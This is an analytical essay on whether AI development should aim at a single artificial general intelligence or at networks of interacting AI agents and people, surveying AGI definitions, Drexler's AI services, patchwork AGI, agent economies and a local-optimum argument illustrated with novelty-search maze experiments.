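# AGI or networks of interacting intelligences as the target of AI development

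## What it means for AI development to have a target

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do the range of mental tasks people can do. Most of the leading AI companies say they are working towards AGI or something close to it, and they usually picture a single system that could do, for example, both a lawyer's work and a chemist's. Some critics think this goal is too vague to guide development. Others think it is the wrong goal, and that the field should aim at, or at least prepare for, a world in which many AI systems and many people interact and together produce what none of them could produce alone.

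In this debate, a target is the result that a field or company uses to choose its projects and judge its progress. It differs from a forecast because someone can expect AGI within five years without working towards it, and a laboratory can work towards it for a decade while doubting that it will succeed.

### How a field comes to have a target

The goals of AI research emerge from what companies promise, what investors fund, what researchers measure and whom laboratories hire, rather than from a central authority.

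OpenAI's 2018 charter gives its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and says that OpenAI will try to build AGI itself. It also promises that if another safety-conscious project comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A company can make that promise only if it thinks of AGI as a threshold that one project will cross before the others. The other large laboratories are less explicit. Google DeepMind describes AI "and ultimately" AGI as a force for historic change, but the short mission statement on its website, to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, doesn't mention AGI. Anthropic's mission, as quoted by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) in *Position*, referred to "transformative AI". Still, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that multiple companies have stated an intention to build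 AGI. *Position*, written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, calls human-level intelligence an "implicit or explicit" guiding goal for many in the field since the Dartmouth conference of 1956.

AGI has also been a target in a commercial contract, although the meaning of the term is disputed. Microsoft put more than $13 billion into OpenAI from 2019 on, and some terms of their contract depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could at first decide when it had done so. New terms in October 2025 required an independent panel of experts to verify AGI, and gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel did so or until 2030, whichever came first. Willison (2026), who traced the AGI clause through the companies' statements, interpreted a further revision in April 2026 as ending it.

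*The Myth of AGI*, by the industry critics Hanna and Bender (2025), cites a leaked agreement in which the companies had defined AGI more bluntly, as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. It also argues that promises of AGI help to motivate Stargate, a huge American programme of AI infrastructure. Funders can change the target before anyone reaches it. At Stargate's launch in January 2025, the investor Masayoshi Son said that AGI was coming very soon and was "not the goal", because superintelligence would come after it.

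Researchers guide their work by benchmarks, standard tests whose scores anyone can compare. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers chase top scores because reputation and funding follow, even where the tests are a poor guide to how a system performs in real use. The paper treats this as one case of what it calls the goal lottery, in which incentives, circumstances or luck lead a field to adopt a goal that its merits do not support. Its historical example is deep learning, the method behind today's models, which the field neglected for decades while industry invested in expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules). Deep learning's revival in the 2010s owed a good deal to hardware that happened to suit it. If the paper is right, the field's choice of AGI as its target is little evidence for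 or against the target's merits, since deep learning also needed luck and proved to be worth pursuing.

There is less evidence about hiring. Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg has the title "Chief AGI Scientist", which shows that a company can build a senior post around the goal, but not how much the goal affects whom the company recruits below him.

### Three definitions of AGI

In OpenAI's charter, AGI means highly autonomous systems that can do most "economically valuable work" better than people. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it more loosely as AI systems "generally smarter than humans".

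Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind define levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. They rate a system on generality (how wide a range of mental tasks it covers) and performance (how it compares with adults who have the relevant skill). A general system is "Competent AGI" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most mental tasks, and they think this level best matches many earlier definitions. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" the 99th, and the top level requires outperforming everyone. The tasks include learning new skills but not physical work. Morris and colleagues don't specify what share of the tasks a system must pass or whether any are compulsory. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider the division into "narrow" and "general" too crude and propose five grades of generality instead.

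A third approach borrows from the psychology of intelligence testing. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system at least as versatile and skilled in mental work as a well-educated adult. It divides mental ability into ten parts, including reasoning, working memory, vision and speed, and gives each a tenth of the total score, so that 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

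To see how these come apart, imagine an office system that does most mental tasks about as well as the middling professional in each trade, but keeps nothing from one job to the next. On Google DeepMind's ladder it is plausibly Competent AGI, provided that lasting memory is not one of the compulsory tasks. It fails OpenAI's test, because Morris and colleagues place that threshold near their "Exceptional" level. It fails the well-educated-adult test too: with a zero for memory storage, its score cannot pass 90%. Now raise its work to the 99th percentile in every trade and leave the memory as it was. If it can carry enough notes into each job to work on its own, it passes OpenAI's test, and it is still stuck at 90% on the other. (Hendrycks and colleagues would doubt the "if". They think that such workarounds break down on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.)

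Definitions of AGI also disagree about real systems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current AI is AGI because it beats a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. Of the several families of definition it considered, only those based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on intelligence testing or on how efficiently a system learns new skills did not support it, and the economic definitions left it undecided without evidence of AI replacing labour.

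On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that for him "we're there", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither named a definition or a test. According to Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026), Legg thought it was too early to say that AGI had arrived. The institute, which Legg helps to direct, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, a stricter standard than "most tasks", the wording of the ladder that Legg co-wrote in 2023. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, by contrast, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that "we got AGI when we started to have language", which puts its arrival several years earlier. There is a separate dispute about whether a goal with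 such varied definitions can guide anything.

Three more terms come up often. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and taking actions. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour fit what its users, developers and society intend. Superintelligence is AI that is more capable than the best humans, or than large organisations, in nearly all fields. Surpassing organisations is a much higher standard, because a system could outperform every individual chemist and still be less capable than a chemical company.

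### The rival target

Hendrycks and colleagues measure AI against one educated person, not against the combined knowledge and skills of all such people. Others start from combined abilities and propose a different target, a network of interacting intelligences. Such a network is made up of many AI systems, usually with people among them, and its results depend on how they communicate, trade, compete and divide work. Markets and scientific disciplines are familiar examples with only humans in them, and the AI versions range from tightly managed teams to open crowds. Noema's *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence* calls intelligence "fundamentally social" and holds that scale alone will not make brains, agents or societies more capable. The same essay allows that AGI may already be here, so people can favour networks without thinking AGI is impossible or far off. Not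 every critic of AGI wants a network. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the paper *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) both argue for specialised systems, which may or may not interact much.

The line between one AI system and many can be blurry. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes testing for AGI by comparing a system with a broad sample of adults on ten mental faculties. The test would cover the whole system that people use, including its tools, and the paper notes that such a system may be able to call on other AI systems. A dozen models behind one interface could therefore pass as one AGI. OpenAI's charter is looser still, because it refers to "systems" in the plural, and a group of them could satisfy a literal reading.

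In December 2026 the strongest models are general, and they also work in large teams. The AGI Society lists GPT-6 Astra at 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, but at 41.4% on AutomationBench. The software around a model can matter as much as the model itself. On ARC-AGI-3, where a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

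Also in September, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof came from an internal model stronger than Astra, and Astra then put it into a form a computer could check. The AGI Society sees this as a reason for caution, because what several systems do together is not evidence of what Astra can do. Someone who cares about networks would be interested in how the systems divided the work.

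### Four questions that the debate runs together

"AGI or networks?" sounds like one question. It is at least four, and different kinds of evidence bear on them.

- Which will arrive first? This asks for a forecast, and the record of current systems bears on it directly.
- Which is the faster route to capable AI? This is about engineering. Would the next billion dollars buy more ability if a laboratory spent it on one better model, or on better ways for models to work together?
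- Which is more worth having? Here values come in: who would hold power, who would benefit, and what would be left for people to do.
- Which should safety work prepare for? That depends on how likely each outcome is, how badly it could go and how long the precautions take to develop. The answer may be an outcome that nobody wants.

Someone can expect a network to arrive first and still think AGI is the better target. Take an engineer who spends her days watching teams of agents split up software projects. She expects that the first thing able to do the full range of human mental work will be a team like that, with no member able to do it alone. On SayIt, a public archive of transcripts, a speaker attributes much the same view to a DeepMind paper, in which AGI emerges from the interaction of many tool-using agents. But her teams need rebuilding for every new kind of job, and when something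 goes wrong she cannot tell whose mistake it was. She may therefore prefer one system that she can carry from field to field, with one developer answerable for it, and see the network as a step towards it. Her position is consistent even if she is wrong about the network's drawbacks.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind seems to hold something near it. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) he calls AI agents a "practice run" for AGI, which he thinks could be four years away or less. Agents come earlier in that sequence, and AGI is what they are practice for. (His remark concerns agents in general, so it is only a loose fit.)

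Whether AGI is a worthwhile target can also depend on timing. In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, Marcus writes that AGI could change the world but is perhaps not the right goal in the near term, and that laboratories should build specialised tools for particular problems. On the same day, he put his name to the well-educated-adult definition of AGI, which shows that someone can want a clear definition of the target without wanting the field to pursue it now.

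Arguments go wrong when they treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. The impressive work that teams of agents already do is a reason to expect more such teams, but the claim that the field should aim at them needs a further premise about value. A laboratory that wants a single AGI can make the reverse mistake and assume that it only needs to make a single system safe. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AGI safety avoids that assumption. As summarised in Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025), its risks include harm that could come from AI agents interacting, with no single system at fault.

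## What counts as a network of interacting intelligences

The best AI agents of 2026 already divide their work among several models, so a loose definition of a network would include much of the AI industry. People who forecast networks or propose them as a goal usually mean something narrower. They disagree about who would own the parts, whether the parts would share a goal, where the network's ability would lie and whether people would be members.

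### AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) starts from the tasks AI systems perform for their users, which he calls services, whereas writers on superintelligence have typically pictured a single mind pursuing its own aims. Each system has a bounded job, such as translation or work on engineering designs. The whole becomes general because one of the services is developing new services. If a customer needs something that no existing system can do, the development services produce a system that can. For Drexler, general intelligence is this capacity to develop new abilities, and no single system has to possess all of them.

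Progress could speed up in the same way. AI research consists of tasks, and as developers automate more of them, the resulting tools help build better ones. The improvement happens across many systems, and none of them has to rewrite itself.

In this picture, agents are one kind of product among others. Drexler denies that a collection of them must behave like one large agent. Each part of a system can pursue a goal rationally while the system as a whole pursues none. For example, each restaurant in a city tries to fill its own tables without anyone trying to fill every table in the city. But he doesn't consider the point settled, and leaves the question of what conditions would keep agent-like behaviour from emerging for further study.

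In Drexler's model, people set the goals, give guidance and monitor the results, acting more as customers and supervisors than as components. Drexler presents the model both as a description of how AI development already works and as a recommendation.

### Patchwork AGI

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites Drexler's model as a precedent and adds the patchwork AGI hypothesis, a forecast that general ability may appear first in a group of agents, none of which has it alone.

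They illustrate the idea with a financial report that four agents can produce together but none could produce alone. Agent A, the orchestrator, splits up the job. It sends B, which can search, to find market news and company filings. C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. D, which can run code, uses the figures and the market context to analyse trends. A then combines the results into a summary.

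Agents in a network can specialize even if they are built on similar models. Developers surround a model with software that steers it through one kind of work, which tends to make it better at that work and sometimes worse at other work.

The hypothesis makes claims about what is possible, about order and about planning, and one could be false even if the others are true.

The possibility claim is that a group can be general when its members are not. In the talk *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment*, Google DeepMind researcher Bullard (2025) uses coalitional skill games to describe such groups. In the standard version, each agent *i* has a set of skills *S*ᵢ, and each task needs a set of skills *R*. A coalition can do the task if *R* lies inside the union of its members' skill sets. The four agents together meet this condition for the financial report, but none of them does alone. By the same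 reasoning, a large enough group could cover every mental task people do. The model's weakness is that it assumes agents can hand over work without overhead or error. Tomašev and colleagues instead treat communication as a precondition and give a large role to shared protocols such as Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, which let agents find and use one another's tools and skills.

The claim about order is that a group will reach AGI before any single system does. The paper observed that no model at the time came close to having all the abilities AGI requires, and that most could not manage software tasks longer than about three hours. The strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If Greg Brockman is right that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, the hypothesis is wrong about the order. Under a definition of AGI that requires lasting memory, the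 order is still undecided.

Tomašev and colleagues also think patchwork AGI could emerge without anyone planning it. Skills might accumulate slowly in a network of agents, or a better orchestrator might suddenly make good use of skills already there. The network might not need an orchestrator if agents can find one another and borrow or buy what they lack. The timing would depend on what it costs businesses to deploy agents. High costs would keep the network sparse, while very low costs could make it grow faster than its safeguards. Because patchwork AGI may not arrive at a clear moment, Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems no member can solve, in enough fields to count as general.

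### Societies of agents and people

In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, published in September, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) also suggest that AGI may arrive through societies of agents whose joint abilities exceed those of any one model, but their network consists of AI agents and people living and working together. The essay appeared at the DeepMind Institute, which publishes its authors' own ideas rather than Google's official view.

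*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), which shares two authors with that paper, set out much of the reasoning six months earlier. In it, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue that human intelligence was always a property of groups. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy. They consider the accounting system more intelligent than he was. They expect AI to extend such systems, with one person directing many agents, one AI serving many people, and groups of people and AIs that keep changing.

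On this view, these societies get their capability mostly from their rules. A court works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. *Agent networks* (Neely, 2026), a commentary on the September essay, quotes it as placing collective intelligence in "the embedded rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms of the scaffold". The scaffold is the software and procedures that connect the models.

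This can only be true up to a point. If ten-year-olds replaced every lawyer and judge in a court, the roles would stay the same but the verdicts would get worse. Neely also reports a more defensible claim from the essay, that a well-organised group can often outperform a single model that is nominally smarter.

### Economies and ecosystems

Michael Jordan, a machine learning researcher, starts from economics. His 2025 paper *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* objects to making human-like intelligence the field's guiding goal, because much of human intelligence is social and cultural in origin. Jordan wants engineers to design whole systems in which people and machines exchange data, goods and services, and to make social welfare part of the design from the start. The participants have their own interests, so incentives matter as much as algorithms. For example, an agent that predicts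 well is of limited use to a market if its owner gains by misreporting the prediction.

*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, a 2022 white paper by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues, emphasises shared beliefs over incentives. It builds on active inference, a theory in which intelligent systems act to reduce their uncertainty about the world. Each agent has a model of its surroundings, and agents share parts of these models so that they can pass beliefs to one another and understand those they receive. The paper proposes a common modelling language and communication protocols for this purpose. In the network it describes, people are full participants, and collective intelligence depends on shared narratives and goals.

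| Version | Who owns the parts | Do the parts share a goal? | Where the ability lies | Are people members? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI services (Drexler) | Left open; services can compete | No; each has a bounded task | In the range of services, and in the development of new ones | Mostly as customers and supervisors |
| Patchwork AGI (Tomašev and colleagues) | One owner or many | In a team, yes; in a market, no | In complementary skills and the routing of work | Only in a weaker sense |
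| Societies of agents and people (Bratton and colleagues) | Many, including firms and governments | Not necessarily; conflict can be useful | Largely in roles and rules | Yes |
| Economic view (Jordan) | Many, with separate interests | No; incentives have to link them | In the design of the whole system | Yes |
| Ecosystems of intelligence (Friston and colleagues) | Left open | Yes, in part | In shared beliefs and communication | Yes |

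Even these differences assume that one can say what the parts are. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, drop that assumption too. They object to a standard definition of intelligence, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, because it starts with a finished agent, a clear boundary around it and a goal, and so leaves out how these came to exist. For them, intelligence includes the process by which a network of interacting elements forms agents and goals. That is a reasonable point about evolution or childhood, but it would be hard to use as a target because a laboratory couldn't tell in advance what it was supposed to build.

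### Hard cases

Suppose a laboratory starts ten thousand copies of one model on the same mathematical problem, with no communication between them, and keeps any correct answer. If each copy has an independent one in ten thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%. The group will more likely than not solve a problem that a single copy would almost certainly fail, even though the copies never interact. Real copies probably make many of the same mistakes, which would lower the group's chance of success.

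None of the five versions gives a good reason to call a group of identical copies a network. In a skill game, adding identical copies does not change the union of skills. For Drexler, the copies are one service in bulk, and his report calls merely replicating agents a naive way to scale up. Jordan's economics does not apply, because one laboratory owns all the copies and they have nothing to trade. The case also shows a problem with identifying networks by looking for groups that do what no member can do. A group may succeed at this through numbers alone, so an observer would also need evidence that the members used one another's work.

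The answer changes once the copies divide the problem. Tomašev and colleagues explicitly allow the members of a patchwork to be copies of one base model. Copies with different tools could have complementary skills, and even similar copies could get around the limit on how much text one model can handle at a time. Evans and colleagues describe agents that copy themselves, give the copies different subtasks and recombine the results, and they consider this a society in the full sense. Whether such a society would be much more capable is a separate question, and Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will raise AI's capabilities dramatically.

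A single model can also generate a dialogue between several perspectives. Evans and colleagues report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 do this in their written reasoning, with the perspectives questioning and correcting one another, although nobody trained the models to do so. The researchers call this a "society of thought" and consider it a small-scale version of the interaction between agents and people.

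The other versions give no support for counting self-dialogue within one model as a network. A patchwork requires several agents, and in his model Drexler deliberately ignores how a system works inside and considers only the service it provides. Evans and colleagues, who do count it, have a forerunner in Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher who argued in the 1980s that a mind is a loose federation of small, mindless processes. *Faster Horses*, a Cosmos Institute essay on AI and collective intelligence, extends Minsky's idea from the parts of one model to systems of many models. But if self-dialogue makes a model a network, then a single AGI in a single data centre could be a network, and a laboratory that wanted only the best single model would be pursuing both targets. Leaving self-dialogue out is therefore more useful for choosing between the targets.

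A company staffed by people and AI agents, such as a hypothetical insurer with forty employees and three thousand agents, looks like an easier case. For Bratton and colleagues it is a network almost by definition. According to Neely, their essay holds that performance does not depend on whether a human, an AI or a group fills a role. Neely agrees about the quality of the work but not about responsibility, because a named person still has to answer for the system. Jordan and Friston would also include the insurer. Drexler's model fits it less well, and would treat the employees as buyers and supervisors of what the agents provide.

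Tomašev and colleagues admit that including humans threatens to make patchwork AGI trivial, because agents with a capable person to help them can already do a great deal. They therefore say that a group with human members can still be a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, only if the agents choose the objectives, coordinate the work and give people only narrow or physical jobs. The insurer fails this condition if its directors set the objectives. The condition is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same paper, which describes mature AGI as an economy of agents in which the main human role is "orchestration and verification", since orchestration includes much of the coordinating. Perhaps they meant the description of the economy loosely, but if the condition is applied strictly, many of the companies that now use agents would not qualify.

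The opposite problem arises in a market of agents with different owners, where it can be unclear whether anyone coordinates at all. For example, agents that book lorries for rival shippers might haggle with agents that represent the drivers. Jordan treats such markets as the ordinary case, and Drexler's competing services and the mixed societies of Bratton and colleagues also fit. Tomašev and colleagues include both firms, which can act as single bodies with their own aims, and markets, which combine separate decisions through prices. Friston's version fits worst because, although the shippers' agents need a common language, their owners would rather they didn't share their beliefs about next week's prices.

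In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues (2025) classify markets of AI agents by whether someone designed them or they emerged on their own, and by how easily their effects pass into the human economy. They expect current trends to lead to a vast agent economy that nobody designed, with few barriers between it and the human economy.

Real groups don't always stay in one category. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) reports observations of the AI Village, where 27 agents have their own computers and memory files and communicate by group chat, email and shared documents. They work on a common goal, such as reducing global poverty, for one to three weeks at a time. Every few weeks they may choose individual goals instead. For example, one agent built a bot to fetch NASA's picture of the day. A definition that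 required a common goal would make the Village a network in some weeks and not in others, even though its members and channels stay the same, which seems a good reason not to require one.

### Networks that would themselves be AGI

Several of these authors expect the network to be AGI, and reject the picture of AGI as one self-contained system. Tomašev and colleagues say AGI may be a "state of affairs" rather than an entity. Bratton and colleagues think AGI may arrive through societies of agents, and the Cosmos Institute essay says that an ecology of agents could add up to AGI when viewed at a high enough level. Drexler's subtitle is *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*.

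Not all of their networks would clearly meet a definition of AGI. Most tests of AGI assume a system that can receive a task and return an answer. Someone who wants a financial report can ask agent A for it, but in a market they can only pay a participant to produce one. A market might contain an agent or a team for every job that people do and still be impossible to test, because the market as a whole can't receive a task. The definition could be stretched to include markets, but then the human economy before computers would already have been a general intelligence. Evans and colleagues would probably accept that, since they say something similar of Sumerian accounting, but someone who wants AGI to mark a new stage in technology has reason to reject it.

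The order of events is also disputed, even within one institute. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), another DeepMind Institute essay, lists four pathways from AGI to superintelligence: larger models with more data, new technical paradigms, AI that improves itself, and better coordination between agents. In this account networks help AI go beyond AGI, whereas Bratton and colleagues describe networks as producing AGI. Both could be true if coordination helps at every stage. Agüera y Arcas has said that AGI came with language models, but he has also co-written an essay in which AGI "may arrive" through societies of agents, so he must be using the word in at least two senses.

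Jordan is the clearest exception, because he wants the field to stop using human-like intelligence as a guide at all. A laboratory that followed Bratton and colleagues could keep AGI as its target and work more on how agents and people work together, while one that followed Jordan would have to judge its progress by something else, such as whether the people who take part in the system end up better off.

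## The argument that aiming at AGI leads to a local optimum

Jordan objects that human-like intelligence, as a goal, leaves out most of what matters in a society. Another objection is that even if AGI is worth having, a field that works towards it step by step might settle on a good outcome and miss a better one. The idea comes from optimisation, the study of how to find the best of many options, where such an outcome is called a "local optimum".

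### Ten designs in a row

Suppose an engineer can build ten versions of a machine, and each version differs only slightly from those next to it. Every version has a score for how well it works.

| Design | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 8 |

She starts at design 1. Her rule is to test the designs on either side and move to the better one if it beats her current design. This takes her to design 2 and then to design 3, which scores 7. She stops there because its neighbours score only 4 and 5. Design 3 is a local optimum because it is better than everything near it but worse than design 9, which scores 10. To reach design 9 one step at a time, she would have to accept scores of 5, 3, 4 and 6 on the way, which she can't do under her rule. If she had started at design 6, the same rule would have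 led her to design 9.

Longer jumps help only if they are long enough to reach a better design. If she may test designs up to four places away, she still finds nothing above 7 and stays where she is. If she may test up to five places away, she finds design 8, jumps to it, and reaches design 9 one step later. But at design 3 she then has to test seven designs instead of two, and in a real project each test might take years.

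If design 3 scored 12 instead of 7 and the other scores stayed the same, the engineer who moves in single steps would make the same moves but end up with the best design in the row. She can't tell the two cases apart without testing design 9, because the neighbouring scores she sees are the same in both. So a whole field settling on one approach is no evidence that a better one exists.

### The argument and its premises

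Han (2024), in *Bridging Today and the Future of Humanity*, applies this idea to AGI. Most of her paper describes a society in the distant future, which she uses to judge current AI safety research. Energy is clean and abundant, perhaps from nuclear fusion or much better solar power. Chips in people's bodies let them take in information without using a device. Robots teach, clean and provide care, and each adapts to the people it serves. A cleaning robot, for example, plans its work around the rooms people are using. People, robots and everyday objects all belong to one vast network, the "Internet of Everything".

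Han describes a path with six stages. In the first, AI learns from large datasets, and in the second it spreads through fields such as medicine and finance, partly as teams of specialised agents. The third stage brings brain-computer interfaces and related technologies. The fourth brings breakthroughs in relativity and quantum mechanics, which allow nearly instant travel. The fifth is a revolution in energy, and the sixth is the Internet of Everything. Han accepts that all this may be more than several decades away.

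The local-optimum argument itself takes up a few sentences of her conclusion. She writes that AGI is not the ultimate goal of AI development, and that treating it as one might limit creativity in the 2020s, trap researchers in "local optima" and make them overlook the real challenges. She adds that AGI is a topic mostly for computer scientists, while a more advanced world would need many disciplines to work together. She gives no measurement of the trap and does not spell out the reasoning. For the argument to work, four things have to be true:

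1. AI development works like a search guided by its goal.
2. Some steps that look like progress towards AGI lead away from something better.
3. The better thing exists.
4. Turning back later is costly.

The claim about cost matters to the argument. If the engineer at design 3 could try the far end of the row whenever she liked, for very little money, stopping at design 3 for a while would do her no harm.

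### How far AI development is a search

Much of the support for the argument comes from two AI researchers, Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), they compare pursuing an objective to the children's game of hot and cold, in which a child looks for a hidden object by walking wherever the other players call "hotter". Benchmark scores play the same role in AI development as the calls of "hotter" and "colder". A team changes something in a model, checks whether the scores go up and keeps the change if they do. At that scale, AI development is a search, often one that moves in small steps.

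The comparison fits the AI field less well. The engineer worked alone, whereas AI has many companies and academic groups with different starting points. A company with enough money can also try a very different approach before any related result suggests that it will work. A field like that gets stuck mainly when its members copy one another. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think this is a real danger, and treat a loss of variety in AI research as a possible sign of it. They are wary even of ARC, a series of reasoning tests meant partly to encourage new approaches, because in practice it gave researchers another set of top scores to chase.

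The goal lottery, their idea that luck or incentives can pick a field's goal, also raises doubt about what guides the field. One of their examples is OpenAI's definition of AGI by "economically valuable work", which they think reduces scientific and social questions to an economic measure. If revenue determines which projects go ahead, then the search is optimizing revenue, and "AGI" is mostly a name for wherever that leads. A company that replaced AGI with "networks" in its mission statement would probably go on selling the same coding agents. A search that optimizes revenue can get stuck in a local optimum, but changing the official target would do little to get it out.

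### When progress towards a goal leads away from it

A Chinese finger trap is a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls, so the wearer must push their fingers further in to get them out. Researchers call a problem like this deceptive because the steps that seem to bring the solution closer do not lead to it. Lehman and Stanley (2011) use this example in *Abandoning Objectives*, where they test how a computer search performs on a deceptive problem.

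In the experiment, a small neural network steered a simulated robot through a maze towards a goal, using the distance to the nearest obstacle in six directions and roughly which way the goal lay. An evolutionary algorithm tested these networks, gave each a reward, and made altered copies of those with the highest rewards, for up to 250,000 trials in a run. The experiment changed only the reward.

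In the ordinary version, a network earns more the closer its robot finishes to the goal. In the rival version, novelty search, the goal plays no part in the reward. Instead the algorithm compares the place where a robot finishes with the places where others have finished, using both the current population and an archive of unusual earlier robots. The reward for a robot *x* is its average difference from the *k* most similar robots:

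ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, μᵢ)

Here μᵢ is the *i*-th most similar robot, and dist is the square of the distance between the places where the two robots finish. If *k* is 3 and the values of dist are 1, 4 and 10, the reward is 5. A robot that finishes in a corner no other robot has reached gets a much larger reward, even if the corner is far from the goal. Lehman and Stanley also ran a version that chose parents at random. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

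| What the algorithm rewards | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze with two outer walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing near the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Finishing somewhere new | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | Not tried |

The hard maze has dead ends that come close to the goal, while the route to the goal first leads away from it. Rewarding robots for finishing close to the goal filled the dead ends with robots and did no better than random choice. Novelty search stopped rewarding robots for finishing in a dead end once enough others had finished there, so the population spread out until one robot reached the goal. In the medium maze, both methods always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, compared with about 56,000 for rewarding closeness.

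Novelty search nearly always failed in the version without the outer walls, because robots could earn a reward by wandering off in slightly different directions across the empty space outside. How the algorithm measured novelty also mattered. When it counted two robots as different only if their distances from the goal differed, it solved the hard maze in 11 runs out of 40, because robots in separate parts of the maze could count as the same. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is "better". They think it is good at finding rough solutions, which a search with an objective can then refine.

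The experiment is awkward support for Han because the robots that aimed at the goal missed the goal itself, not somewhere better. Applied directly to AI, the result suggests that aiming at AGI may be a poor way to reach it, and a laboratory that wanted AGI could accept this and explore more. Novelty search also did not help anyone decide where the goal should be. Lehman and Stanley had fixed that in advance, and the program checked every robot against it.

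It is also unclear whether the route to AGI is deceptive in this way. Stanley and Lehman accept that objectives work well for modest aims, such as making a factory 5% more efficient, but argue against using them for ambitious ones, such as building a convincingly human AI. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* states as a general rule that the more ambitious the objective, the less a searcher can learn from measures of progress towards it. Yet general models have improved a great deal since 2015 while their developers measured progress towards generality, so those measures can't have been useless. They could still mislead later on, since the robots heading into a dead end also kept getting closer to the goal until they reached the last wall.

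Han's argument works only if the steps towards AGI lead away from the Internet of Everything, and her own description of it makes that hard to believe. The robots in her future learn and adapt "much like a human child", and she calls them real artificial intelligence, in contrast to the statistical systems of the early 21st century. A machine that can learn whatever a child can learn is at least close to AGI. Her network would contain millions of such machines, so building it seems to require developing AGI first. She can still say that the field should not stop at AGI, but many people who want AGI, including Masayoshi Son, agree with that.

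A more modest version of the claim is easier to defend. Tests of a single system give no credit for handing over half-finished work clearly or for bargaining with an agent that has a different owner. If these skills matter in a network and laboratories neglect them because they don't raise scores, models could improve on the tests while becoming less useful in networks. This is plausible, but the neglect would be limited, because laboratories already sell models that work in teams and so have a reason to train the missing skills.

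### Whether there is a higher peak

AGI can only be a *local* optimum if something else is better, and nobody has measured how good the Internet of Everything would be. The engineer could build design 9 and score it, but the Internet of Everything depends on advances in physics and energy that may never come. Even if they do, Han says it is uncertain whether the new world would make people happier. She writes that machines might leave people with fewer tasks and more predictable lives, but also with more time for reflection. This uncertainty leaves the argument incomplete, because happiness is presumably a large part of the score.

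The nearer versions of a network are easier to examine because many of their parts already exist. Researchers can give the same task to a team of agents and to a single model and compare the results. But that measures ability, while Jordan would judge a system by how well its participants fare. Each design in the row of ten had one score, whereas people would score a real outcome differently. Someone who owns shares in a laboratory may give a high score to a future that someone who has lost their job would score low.

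The best reply for a critic of AGI is that a better approach can exist before anyone has measured how much better it is. In the 1980s, nobody had shown how much better deep neural networks might be than expert systems, but the field would still have been wrong to ignore them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues attribute some of the neglect of deep learning to gatekeeping against unpopular research programmes, which could happen again.

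The example has two weaknesses. It is chosen with hindsight, since people remember the neglected idea that turned out to be right and forget the many that were rightly neglected. It also does not support any particular alternative to AGI. Expert systems were narrow, and the field escaped that local optimum by moving towards today's much more general models, so this history is, if anything, evidence against returning to specialised systems.

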